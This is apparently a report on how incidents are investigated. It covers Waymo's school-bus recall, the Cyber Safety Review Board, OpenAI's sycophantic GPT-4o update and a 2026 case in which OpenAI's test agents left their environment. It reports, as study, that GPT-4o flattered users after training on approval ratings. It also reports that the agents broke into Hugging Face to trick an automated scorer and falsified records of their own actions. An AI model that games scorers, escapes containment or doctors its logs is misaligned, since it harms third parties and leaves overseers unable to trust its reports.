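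The violations may also have a persistent cause in how Waymo builds its software. In an article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev, Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, suggested that they might come from a shift towards end-to-end learning, in which one model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Older designs use separate modules to recognise objects and apply explicit safety rules. If Cummings is right, fixing one behaviour at a time would leave the underlying problem in place. But Waymo says it uses a mixture of the two approaches, and its account of the fault suggests a simpler cause, an old feature that went wrong when engineers changed another part of the system. Under either design, tests with stopped school buses might have caught that fault before release. The recall report does not explain why Waymo's testing missed it, and the answer could still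 be useful many releases later.

### Matching findings to versions

The preliminary report identifies the car's software only as Waymo's fifth-generation system. That name covers the releases before the fault, the faulty releases and the repaired ones, so a reader has to compare the dates to infer that the car had the fix.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), its letter to Waymo of 3 December, NHTSA asked for the exact version of the system involved in each incident, including software and hardware updates. For each relevant change since March 2020, it asked which versions came before and after, which cars received the change, why Waymo made it and whether the company had withdrawn the old version. It also asked about changes planned for the next 120 days, which would let investigators test the current version before Waymo replaced it. A company that does not answer fully risks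 fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

The NTSB's final report should specify which software releases the board tested for each finding. If the board finds that cars misread flashing lights in poor weather, for example, Waymo and other readers would need to know whether the current release was among those tested. A finding about the training of remote agents also needs dates, because Waymo can change the training without releasing software.

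For now, outsiders cannot do this matching. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA sent the company a similar list of questions. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank.

The NTSB investigation was still open in November 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between January 2027 and January 2028. That is plausible, since the board took 20 months to investigate the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018.

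By then the cars may have stopped making the mistake. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the 2,895 cars in NHTSA's query make up nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns. If Waymo expands to 20,000 vehicles, as it reportedly plans to, those cars would be about one in seven.

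### How a general-purpose model would differ

A general-purpose model would be harder to investigate than Waymo's cars. The cars do one job, and state law defines the error precisely. The school district has its own cameras, so it could show without Waymo's records that violations had continued after the fix. Waymo also knows which software each car is running and could replace the faulty release across its fleet in 12 days.

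People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, often with no rule that settles whether an answer was wrong. Other companies build it into products with their own instructions and tools, so the same version can behave differently from one product to another. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot update or withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

The United States also has no recall system for frontier AI models. Waymo had to tell NHTSA which software releases were faulty, what it thought had gone wrong and when it had fixed them. An AI developer that fixed a similar fault in a chatbot would have no general duty to file such a report, and investigators might first have to find out that the model had changed.

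## The Cyber Safety Review Board: software incidents reviewed in five to eight months

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which completed three reviews between 2022 and 2024, is the closest the United States has come to an investigation board for software. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, a few months after the discovery that Russian hackers had entered government networks through an update from the software company SolarWinds. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as a federal advisory body loosely modelled on the NTSB. Greene led the team that drafted the president's order and later sat on the board. Its members, 15 in the first review, were senior officials from agencies such as the FBI and security specialists from private companies. Like the NTSB, the board could make recommendations but not enforce them.

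| | Log4j flaw | Lapsus$ hacking group | Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review began | 25 Feb 2022 | 2 Dec 2022 | 11 Aug 2023 |
| Date on the report | 11 Jul 2022 | 24 Jul 2023 | 20 Mar 2024 |
| Report published | 14 Jul 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 2 Apr 2024 |
| Start to publication | 139 days | 251 days | 235 days |
| Contributors | Nearly 80 organisations and individuals | Nearly 40 organisations and individuals | 20 organisations |
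| Recommendations | 19 | 10 | 25 |

The start date used for the Log4j review is the board's first meeting, and for the other two it is the government's announcement. The publication dates come from SiliconANGLE's *DHS review board declares Log4j an ‘endemic vulnerability’* (2022), Workplace Privacy Report and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

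At the median pace of one flagship every 75 days, an AI developer would release about two flagships during a review as long as the first, and about three during one as long as either of the others. Investigators could usually still have tested the old model when the review ended. Of the seven flagships that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in or just before the second half of 2025, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview became unavailable within eight months.

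The board's reviews look slower when counted from the incident, as NTSB investigations are. The Log4j report came out about seven months after the flaw became public, and the Microsoft report nine and a half months after the first victim noticed the intrusion. The Lapsus$ report came out 16 months after the group's last known public message, close to the 18 months the NTSB spent on Alaska Airlines flight 1282. These times are longer partly because the board had to wait for the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security to assign it a case.

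### Log4j and Lapsus$

Log4j is a free software component that records what a program is doing, and developers had built it into thousands of products. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba privately reported a flaw in Log4j that could give attackers broad control of a computer. Someone made the flaw public before the volunteers who maintain Log4j had released a fix.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) says the board had "no crash site or damaged vehicle to inspect", so its members relied on interviews and written answers. They found that the volunteers who maintained Log4j had followed established procedures. Users had the harder problem, because many did not know which of their systems contained Log4j. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted, although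 the board warned that many organisations kept no records that would show its use.

The board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unrepaired copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Its report came out months after upgrades became available, but early in the time the board expected the problem to last. The same could happen with an AI model whose weights people have downloaded.

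Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into dozens of well-defended companies in 2021 and 2022. In its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), the Cyber Safety Review Board examined the methods of Lapsus$ and similar groups but did not try to settle who had carried out each attack. It reported that the hackers often took over a victim's phone number to intercept login codes sent by text message, and that they also entered companies through outside contractors. The board recommended that organisations stop using text messages and voice calls to confirm logins, and that phone companies make it harder to transfer a number to another SIM card.

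Lapsus$ no longer appeared to be active under that name when the report came out, but its techniques were still in use. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) cites attacks in September 2023, a month after the report was published, as further evidence that the report's advice was timely. The board was judging its own work, but the advice did not depend on Lapsus$ surviving, because companies could use it against anyone who tried the same techniques.

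### Why the reviews were quick

The board's members were already experts and kept their regular jobs, so the government did not have to recruit and train investigators before the first review. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government and private networks, supplied staff. Companies took part voluntarily, so the board avoided court fights over evidence.

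The board also did little technical investigation of its own. In the Microsoft case, it could draw on work by the company, the FBI, CISA and the security firm Wiz, and it concentrated on which practices had let the attackers in and what other organisations did better. It published without knowing how the hackers had obtained the key they used, which Microsoft was still investigating. The board still had enough evidence to recommend changes, though an air accident board with a similar gap would struggle to name a probable cause.

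Greene thinks the questions should have been narrower still. He argues that the board should investigate specific incidents, as it did at Microsoft, and leave broad subjects such as a family of hacking groups to researchers. Industry already knew a great deal about Lapsus$, and in his view the government had no special insight to add. The Lapsus$ review was also the slowest of the three.

### What the design cost

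The president's order gave the board 90 days for its first review. In an October 2022 assessment, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) said this was too short and that it had needed nearly 136 days. It proposed a target of 120 days for later reviews, with room to take longer. The next two reviews each took more than 220 days, counting only to the date on the report. The board did not reach every affected sector in its first review, and it named medical devices and home networking equipment among the gaps.

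CISA was supposed to provide five full-time employees, but the board said it had not had enough staff. Its members, who were senior people with other jobs, made up for the shortage in their own time, which the board called unsustainable. The NTSB put 50 to 60 people on the Reagan National collision alone.

Voluntary cooperation worked best when organisations had little to hide. The board called Log4j an "easy" case in this respect, because the flaw affected thousands of organisations and few of them were under investigation for it. Some still refused to provide information. Several victims of Lapsus$ declined to take part in the second review, and the board said their absence had limited what it could learn. It asked Congress for a limited power to subpoena evidence. The Department of Homeland Security, to which the board belonged, proposed giving it a permanent legal basis in *A Bill to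 Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress did not pass the bill. Recent proposals for an AI board include a similar subpoena power.

Private-sector members brought expertise but also conflicts of interest. Greene says that members frequently had to withdraw from cases because of their links to the companies involved. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was deputy chair for the first two reviews but is not among the 12 members named in the Microsoft report. The report gives no reason for her absence, but Google competes with Microsoft and was also a witness. Greene proposes letting the board appoint temporary voting members to replace those who withdraw.

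The board's connection to CISA caused another problem. When Chinese hackers broke into US phone companies in 2024, some victims feared that anything they told CISA during the emergency would reach the board. Greene, then a senior official there, spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He now argues that the board should be separate from CISA and should not open a review until an incident is under control. Waiting would protect the emergency response, but evidence could be lost in the meantime. In the Microsoft case, the board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier than the records showed, because companies commonly keep the relevant logs for only 30 days. An investigation board could avoid both problems by asking companies to preserve their logs immediately and holding interviews later.

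The president had ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, but the board started with Log4j and never reviewed SolarWinds. None of the four reviews that Greene lists covers it. The board could not take up the case on its own authority.

### The stolen Microsoft key

When someone signs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that saves them from re-entering their password for every action. The company signs its tokens with a secret key so that its computers can verify them. A hacking group linked to the Chinese government obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department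 alone.

The intrusion depended on two technical faults. First, the key still worked in 2023, although Microsoft had created it in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. Second, the key was meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's business email service also accepted passes signed with it. This happened because Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that distinguished them. Together, these faults gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

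The State Department noticed unusual activity on 15 June 2023 and alerted Microsoft the next day. By 27 June, Microsoft had cancelled the key and cleared the credentials derived from it. The hackers almost immediately switched to phishing, which suggested that the fix had worked. The Secretary of Homeland Security announced the review more than six weeks later. A board report that covered only the key would have described a danger that Microsoft had removed nine months before publication.

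Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to determine which was correct. CISA tried to recreate the attack but could not forge a token without the stolen key. It used its own tokens to reproduce the later steps, and concluded from this that the hackers could not have read the emails without leaving traces in one particular log. Investigators who cannot obtain a withdrawn AI model may similarly be able to test the tools and permissions around it, but not the model's own part in the incident.

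### The company behind the key

The board spent much of its report on why the old key still worked and why Microsoft had not noticed its misuse. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process caused a major outage. It had not built an automatic system to replace them, or an alert to tell staff that a key was too old. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked.

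Microsoft also depended on a customer to discover the theft. The State Department had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. The Commerce Department had not bought those logs, so it could not review what the intruders had done. In another lapse, Microsoft had allowed an employee of a newly acquired company to connect a compromised laptop to its network, and the same hackers used it there in 2021. Microsoft suspected a link between the two intrusions but had no direct evidence.

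From these and other decisions, the board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul, a problem that cancelling the key could not fix. In January 2024, during the review, Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had entered some of its employees' email accounts. The board saw this as a sign that the company had still not made the necessary changes. But it had not investigated the second intrusion, so it could not show that the two had the same cause.

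The board's judgement about Microsoft's culture is harder to verify than a fault in code. It relied partly on comparisons with Google, Amazon and Oracle, which had a commercial interest in looking safer than Microsoft. But the central facts came from Microsoft, which told the board that it had stopped replacing the keys and had no alert for old ones.

Microsoft's own post-mortem gave the best evidence of how the company was run. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the hackers had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Soon afterwards, it realised that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but described the errors as "not material". The board had no power to order a public correction, but its repeated questions led Microsoft to publish one on 12 March 2024, eight days before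 the date on the board's report. For the six months in between, customers had reason to think that Microsoft knew how the theft had happened.

### What Microsoft changed, and when

| Date | Change | Stage of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 24–27 Jun 2023 | Cancels the stolen key and clears related credentials | Before it began |
| After the intrusion | Stops its business services accepting consumer keys, replaces other signing keys and improves monitoring | Before and possibly during it |
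| Nov 2023 | Announces the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme | During it |
| 12 Mar 2024 | Corrects its post-mortem | During it |
| May 2024 | Chief executive Satya Nadella tells all staff to put security first | After publication |

The technical repairs came before the final report and did not result from it. Microsoft also launched the Secure Future Initiative before the report, though the prospect of an official review may have encouraged it to do so. Board member Rob Joyce described the programme as part of the company's response and said he had seen significant efforts to improve security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

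Nadella's instruction is the change most clearly connected with publication. The board had asked him to take direct charge of the company's security culture, and he told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Greene credits the board with moving one of the world's most valuable companies to act, but he advised the board's chair during the review, so he has reason to think well of it. The instruction also does not show that employees changed what they did, and the board lost its members less than ten months after publication, before it could check whether they had.

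### Dismissal and possible successors

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. In his memo, he referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that had broken into nine US telecommunications companies. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that the board's non-government members had been removed. Greene says the administration dismissed the members and had appointed no replacements by September 2025.

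One of the dismissed members said that the Salt Typhoon review was still at an early stage and that the board had taken several years to work out how to operate. Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected that any new members would have to start again (see Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025)). The board had existed only by presidential order, which made it easy to set up and easy to dismiss its members, whereas the NTSB was established by an act of Congress.

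The Trump administration kept Biden's order in force. In February 2025, a senior official told senators that the Department of Homeland Security would re-form the board "at the right time". Four Democratic senators asked the department in May to re-form it (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). The board was still empty in November 2026, when failures hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, JPMorgan Chase and a classified National Security Agency network within six days.

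Officials did not link any of these failures to hackers. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that Microsoft wrote its own post-mortem and that the FAA investigated its ground stop with the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the affected sites. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, accepts that such explanations may be accurate but would like an independent body to check them. Microsoft's account of the stolen key was mistaken, which is a good reason to have independent checks.

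Two bills could lead to a successor. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, members of both parties backed a bill for a joint cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Neither had become law by early December 2026.

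## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a developer's own review within days

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, three days after it had finished releasing it. It published a detailed post-mortem four days later. The Cyber Safety Review Board's quickest review took 139 days. But OpenAI's review covered only that update, and courts are still examining whether GPT-4o was dangerous before it.

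The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared toward winning people's approval at the expense of quality. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that such a model may learn to exploit the quirks of the people who rate it instead of improving its responses.

### From release to post-mortem

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

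The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, users' complaints and OpenAI's monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

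OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday 29 April. The company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and not enough to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". OpenAI published the post-mortem on 2 May, and Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage.

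The faulty version was in use for about five days. An outside investigator who took a week to arrive could not have tested it without OpenAI's help.

### What went wrong in training

OpenAI updates a model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good responses written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it answers prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

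The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal can reward flattery. OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the rating and user approval for the rest, the honest answer rates higher, at 7.2 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer rates higher, at 7.2 to 6.4, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

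The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it confirmed that the update was at fault but did not show which part. OpenAI could have found out by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but the post-mortem reports no such experiment.

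### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test questions and then tries it on a small number of users. The April update's results looked good in both. But the user trial, like the new reward signal, mainly measured whether people liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on it.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model. Some said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it did not require models to be tested for flattery before release. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse.

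The company had to choose between trusting good test results and heeding a vague warning from its testers. It released the update and later described this as "the wrong call". It is hard to judge how bad the decision was without knowing how often testers had voiced similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and the post-mortem does not include that information.

| Cause | Kind | What would remove it |
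|---|---|---|
| This particular mix of reward signals and other changes | Version-specific | The rollback |
| Training on users' immediate approval | Persistent | Less weight on approval, or stronger signals to balance it |
| No test for flattery before release | Persistent | Adding one |
| User trials that mostly measured what people liked | Persistent | Also measuring flattery and longer-term effects |
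| Preferring good test results to testers' doubts | Persistent | Allowing those doubts to block a release |
| Releasing an update without announcing it | Persistent | Publishing changes and known limitations |

The rollback dealt with only the first of these causes, and OpenAI promised to work on the others. It said it would add tests for flattery, improve its user trials, announce even subtle updates and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. These promises are the part of the post-mortem most relevant to later models, and OpenAI made them a week after the faulty release.

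### Why OpenAI was fast, and what outsiders could not check

OpenAI had the usage data, the training records and a working copy of the previous version, and it could replace the model without anyone's permission. It could also publish its findings without waiting for other parties to comment. An investigation board would have had to ask OpenAI for all the evidence and then persuade it to act.

These advantages do not guarantee a quick repair. Waymo had them too, and its faulty release was in wide use for about two months. OpenAI's fault was easier to notice because it showed up in ordinary conversations. Willison wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about it. If the model had given bad advice only in rare circumstances, OpenAI might have found nothing in two days of monitoring.

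Outsiders could not check most of the explanation because OpenAI did not publish the weights of the reward signals, the results of the user trial or the testers' comments. The post-mortem also leaves out who approved the release and whether anyone came to harm during those five days. It is detailed and includes several facts that embarrass the company, which makes it more believable. But Microsoft's mistaken post-mortem on its stolen key was also detailed. Microsoft corrected it only under pressure from the Cyber Safety Review Board, and no comparable body was questioning OpenAI.

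OpenAI also set the scope of its own review. It examined why the April update was more sycophantic than the previous version, which it called "more balanced" and treated as safe for users to return to. The first lawsuit over a death attributed to ChatGPT challenges that assumption.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), they allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. If they are right, the danger existed before the update, and the rollback may have returned users to the version Raine had been using.

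OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing in November 2025, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both claims could be true even if the chatbot made things worse, and a review of one faulty update could not determine whether the chatbot did.

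| Date | Legal cases | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Raine's parents file their suit | Removed when GPT-5 comes out, then restored for paying users |
| Early Feb 2026 | A judge approves the coordination of 12 California cases | Due to leave on 13 February |
| Jul 2026 | About two dozen suits, with lawyers expecting at least 50 | Gone for five months |
| Aug 2026 | A judge appoints the plaintiffs' lead lawyers | Gone for almost six months |
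| Oct 2026 | Eight states and several private plaintiffs file new suits | Gone for eight months |
| Nov 2026 | California sues | Gone for nine months |

The coordinated cases come from several California counties, and one court in San Francisco will handle the shared issues before trial, including whether GPT-4o was a defective product (Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*). The request for coordination describes eight cases, five of which involve the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)).

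The courts have moved slowly. The judge who approved the coordination also paused the 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Six months later, the new judge was still organising the plaintiffs' legal team. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when Raine's parents sued, and it has released seven newer flagships since.

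OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Outside software could still use a version of GPT-4o at that point, but this was an imperfect substitute for investigators because ChatGPT ran a custom version. OpenAI had made five major updates to that custom version by May 2025, so people who used "GPT-4o" in different months were using different models. To test the version that a particular person used, an expert would need to get it from OpenAI, if the company had kept it.

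Even after a company has withdrawn a model, courts can learn much of what they need without running it, including what the company knew in 2025. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects the plaintiffs to seek OpenAI's internal safety tests, which could show what the testers had noticed and how the company responded. In a separate federal case over a murder-suicide, the judge refused to make the plaintiffs wait for the state proceedings. He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI might have known different things about self-harm and violence towards others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

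State governments have raised similar questions in lawsuits. Florida sued in June 2026 and accused OpenAI of concealing serious risks. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states that sued in October allege that the company made unfounded safety claims and rushed from one release to the next without enough testing. The states also cite the 2026 Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's autonomous agents. California's November suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

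Lawsuits can force a company to disclose records it would never put in a post-mortem, but they are a poor substitute for a safety investigation. A court decides whether a company is liable for particular harms and doesn't have to work out how other developers could avoid them. Many cases also settle before a court decides what happened. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the states' claims resemble those Meta settled in August 2026.

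### Did OpenAI learn from it?

OpenAI did start measuring flattery. Its system card for GPT-5, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, compares GPT-5 with the most recent version of GPT-4o. On prompts designed to elicit flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In a sample of real ChatGPT responses, flattery was 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, but they are good evidence that it had filled the most obvious gap in its testing within about three months.

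The pressure to make models flatter users remains. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. This supports OpenAI's account of how training on user approval can make a model sycophantic, and it means that a developer may lose users by fixing the problem.

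OpenAI met this resistance when it removed GPT-4o in August 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style. Some users had grown attached to it, and their protests persuaded the company to bring it back. OpenAI says their feedback then shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the model is. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, but OpenAI was again responding to what users said they liked, so it needed its new flattery tests to work.

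Other developers face the same problem. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, a group of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, about the rise in sycophantic responses. The states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 still object to sycophancy and allege that the company used it to make people dependent on ChatGPT. Their complaints refer to some of OpenAI's models and do not establish how much its current ones flatter users.

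OpenAI's promise to let testers' doubts block a release is harder to verify than its promise to add a test for flattery. The company can publish each model's score on the test, but outsiders seldom learn what testers said before a release.

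## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: an outside investigation in five weeks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reviewed the GPT-4o update alone, but this time it also let three outsiders examine its records. Two came from METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. They published their report 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. They could work this quickly because OpenAI cooperated and AI agents read most of the evidence. But OpenAI limited what they could investigate, and their agreement with it excluded most questions about persistent causes.

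| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the intrusion ended |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 Jul | Agents leave the test environment and break into Hugging Face | – |
| 16 Jul | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
| 19 Jul | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | 6 |
| 20 Jul | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | 7 |
| 21 Jul | OpenAI discloses its role | 8 |
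| 25 Jul | OpenAI stops running the main model involved | 12 |
| 29 Jul | OpenAI agrees terms with the outside investigators | 16 |
| 26 Aug | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports | 44 |
| 9 Sep | Senator Josh Hawley writes to OpenAI to open an inquiry | 58 |
| 30 Sep | Hawley's subcommittee holds a hearing | 79 |

The dates up to 25 July come from OpenAI's technical report. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned only a week after the event that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Before that, on 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

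The outside report came out 44 days after the intrusion ended. The NTSB's preliminary report on the Reagan National collision took 41 days. Both reports described in detail what happened and left the deeper causes for later. The NTSB went on to investigate those causes, but the agreement with OpenAI did not provide for a second stage.

### Three visits

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators planned a single two-day visit. They arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July and began with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected. A transcript is the record of one agent's run, including its actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. The investigators also had a reconstructed set of about 150,000 entries from an improvised message board where the agents had left messages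 for one another. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries.

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of relevant activity | What the investigators could report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 Jul | About 80, rising to about 285 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 Aug | About 285 | Roughly 30% | How agents reasoned about ethical limits, and the main kinds of message they exchanged |
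| 15–16 Aug | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | Who wrote and read the messages, the order of events, and agents' tampering with their own records |

In their first draft, submitted on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know enough about how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or how much was missing. Two days later they proposed that OpenAI provide broader data to settle the matter, or that they continue with the data they had, as long as they could describe its limits clearly. OpenAI chose the second option because the broader data would take substantial extra time to assemble, and it invited them back to ask questions and continue their analysis.

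During the second visit, the investigators estimated how much evidence they were missing. They took 100 messages at random from the board, picked out the 15 about the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agent for only three. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. The result still strongly suggested that they were working from a minority of the evidence, and they said so in the draft they submitted on 7 August.

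OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them to the transcripts it had provided. Because the search missed some authors, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%. It told the investigators this on 12 August and invited them back to study a more complete set.

For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, much as the investigators had proposed. The investigators ran their test again and concluded that agents in the new set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many of the transcripts were missing short stretches, so the records covered a little over 90% of that activity.

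The last visit made the findings more certain and also changed them. With nearly all the transcripts, the investigators could put events in order by following a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that acted on it. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in an estimated 7% or more of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. If they had published the draft of 7 August, they would have finished almost three weeks sooner but would not have discovered the falsified records.

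The report also corrected the public account of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, and that most were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. People had previously believed that the agents were looking for the answers themselves, as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* admits of its own coverage. A developer that believed this earlier account might have concentrated on hiding its answer keys better, which would not have stopped this attack.

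The work at OpenAI's offices took only six of the 28 days between the agreement and publication. OpenAI had drafts for comment for another nine or ten days, which is shorter than the comment period for a draft air accident report but was about a third of the total.

### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Even if they averaged only one million tokens each, they would contain about a billion words, and one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to finish them.

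The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest public model at the time. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, traced messages to their authors and picked out passages for the humans to check. The work used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. METR wrote that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the same time without AI.

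The investigators needed OpenAI's help to analyze the evidence as well as to obtain it. GPT-5.6 Sol's safety filters at first interfered with the analysis because the transcripts were about hacking, so OpenAI gave the investigators access to the model without the filters. It also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. An investigator who had the transcripts but only an ordinary customer's account would have worked much more slowly.

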